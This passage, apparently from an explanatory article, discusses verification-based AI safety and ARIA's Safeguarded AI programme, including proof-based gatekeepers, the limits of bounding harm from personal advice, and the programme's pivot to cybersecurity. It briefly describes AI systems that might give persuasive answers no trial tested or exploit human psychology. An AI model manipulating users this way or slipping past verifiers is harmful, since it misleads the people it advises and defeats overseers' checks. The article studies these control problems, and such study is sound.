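| Make only sequences on an approved list | the machine | refuses everything new |
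| Make nothing that could enter human cells | the machine and many pairs of proteins | refuses some therapies and misses other harms |
| Make nothing that could harm anyone | the machine, human bodies, ecosystems and people's intentions | nobody knows how to build the model |

Even with an approved list, the board needs biological knowledge to decide which sequences are safe, though it can take its time and use evidence from experiments. The list is least helpful for new medicines, where an AI might be most valuable.

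Dickson raises a practical doubt that applies to every row. A proof describes a particular machine, and a customer can't easily confirm that their own machine has the same circuits and no hidden changes. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie each proof to its machine, but agrees that people would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

### Advising a person

Suppose a man asks an AI whether he should lend his savings to his brother, who wants to open a restaurant. The result of the AI's answer depends on the brother's habits, the landlord, the competition, the man's health and what he does with the answer, but the AI's only information about his situation is what he has typed.

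If a cautious model allows the man to do anything after reading the answer, it includes a course of events in which he loses everything, whatever the AI writes. Comparing this with what would happen if the AI stayed silent doesn't help, because the model also allows for him to keep his money safe if he gets no answer and gamble it away if he gets one. The safety bound is therefore 100 per cent for "yes", for "no" and for "ask an accountant". To lower it, someone would have to rule out one possible reaction after another, using facts about this man and the people around him.

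Dalrymple and colleagues consider a different rule, that the AI must not give advice it believes is harmful. Checking this wouldn't require a model of the man's life, but it would require a reliable way to find out what the AI believes, which is difficult when people can't read the system's inner workings. The rule would also allow harmful advice if the AI mistakenly believed it was harmless.

If 3,000 people in a trial followed an AI's advice about family loans and none were seriously harmed, the risk for similar people would probably be low. But a bad loan may take years to do damage, and by then the developers may have replaced the AI. The AI also writes new advice for each person, so an AI that has learned to give persuasive answers could give later users answers that no one in the trial received.

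Narrower kinds of advice are easier to check. If a patient asks how much of a medicine to take, a verifier can prove that the AI's answer lies within the limits on the leaflet. This check is useful, and it relies mostly on knowledge from earlier trials. The man with the savings has no comparable set of limits to check advice against, and an AI allowed to state only general facts about loans would not answer his question.

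For advice like this, the argument against local refinement is strong, and Ammann doesn't claim that the method can handle it. She wants guarantees for AI systems that may be too dangerous to talk to directly because they could exploit human psychology. A critic asked how anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Ammann's approach mostly avoids needing one by having the AI work on technical problems and return solutions that a verifier can check, but this gives up open conversation with such an AI.

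### ARIA's change of course

The largest test of these ideas so far is the Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The programme originally aimed to build support for gatekeepers by showing that AI could do valuable work in physical systems under mathematical guarantees. Part of the money was for a team to develop specialized AI for writing models and proofs.

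ARIA cancelled that part shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected. He had come to think that most of the necessary abilities would soon arrive without ARIA's help, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. The programme would instead build a broader set of tools for any capable AI to use.

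In the May 2026 plan, Ammann gives the same reason and adds that agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely. The new aim is to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

Neither reason is that world models proved too hard to build or that their uncertainty was too widely spread. ARIA described its conviction in the programme's vision as unchanged. Dalrymple chose software partly because researchers can quickly test whether an idea works there. The first demonstration he had in mind was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. Even a complete success would provide evidence only about a system that engineers had designed for verification, not about open-ended actions.

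The new plan is still to move on to energy, transport and medical devices. Its goals are more modest for ecology, epidemics and the economy, where Ammann doesn't aim to certify AI systems that act on their own. For models in these areas, she writes, it may be necessary to verify consistency instead of correctness. In a consistent economic model, for example, the money households spend might have to equal the money that shops and others receive. Checking this can expose mistakes, but a consistent model can still make false predictions, so consistency alone can't provide a safety bound for the real economy.

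The programme runs until the end of 2027. Ammann says it is an open question how fast its methods can spread from cybersecurity to other kinds of engineering and decision-making.
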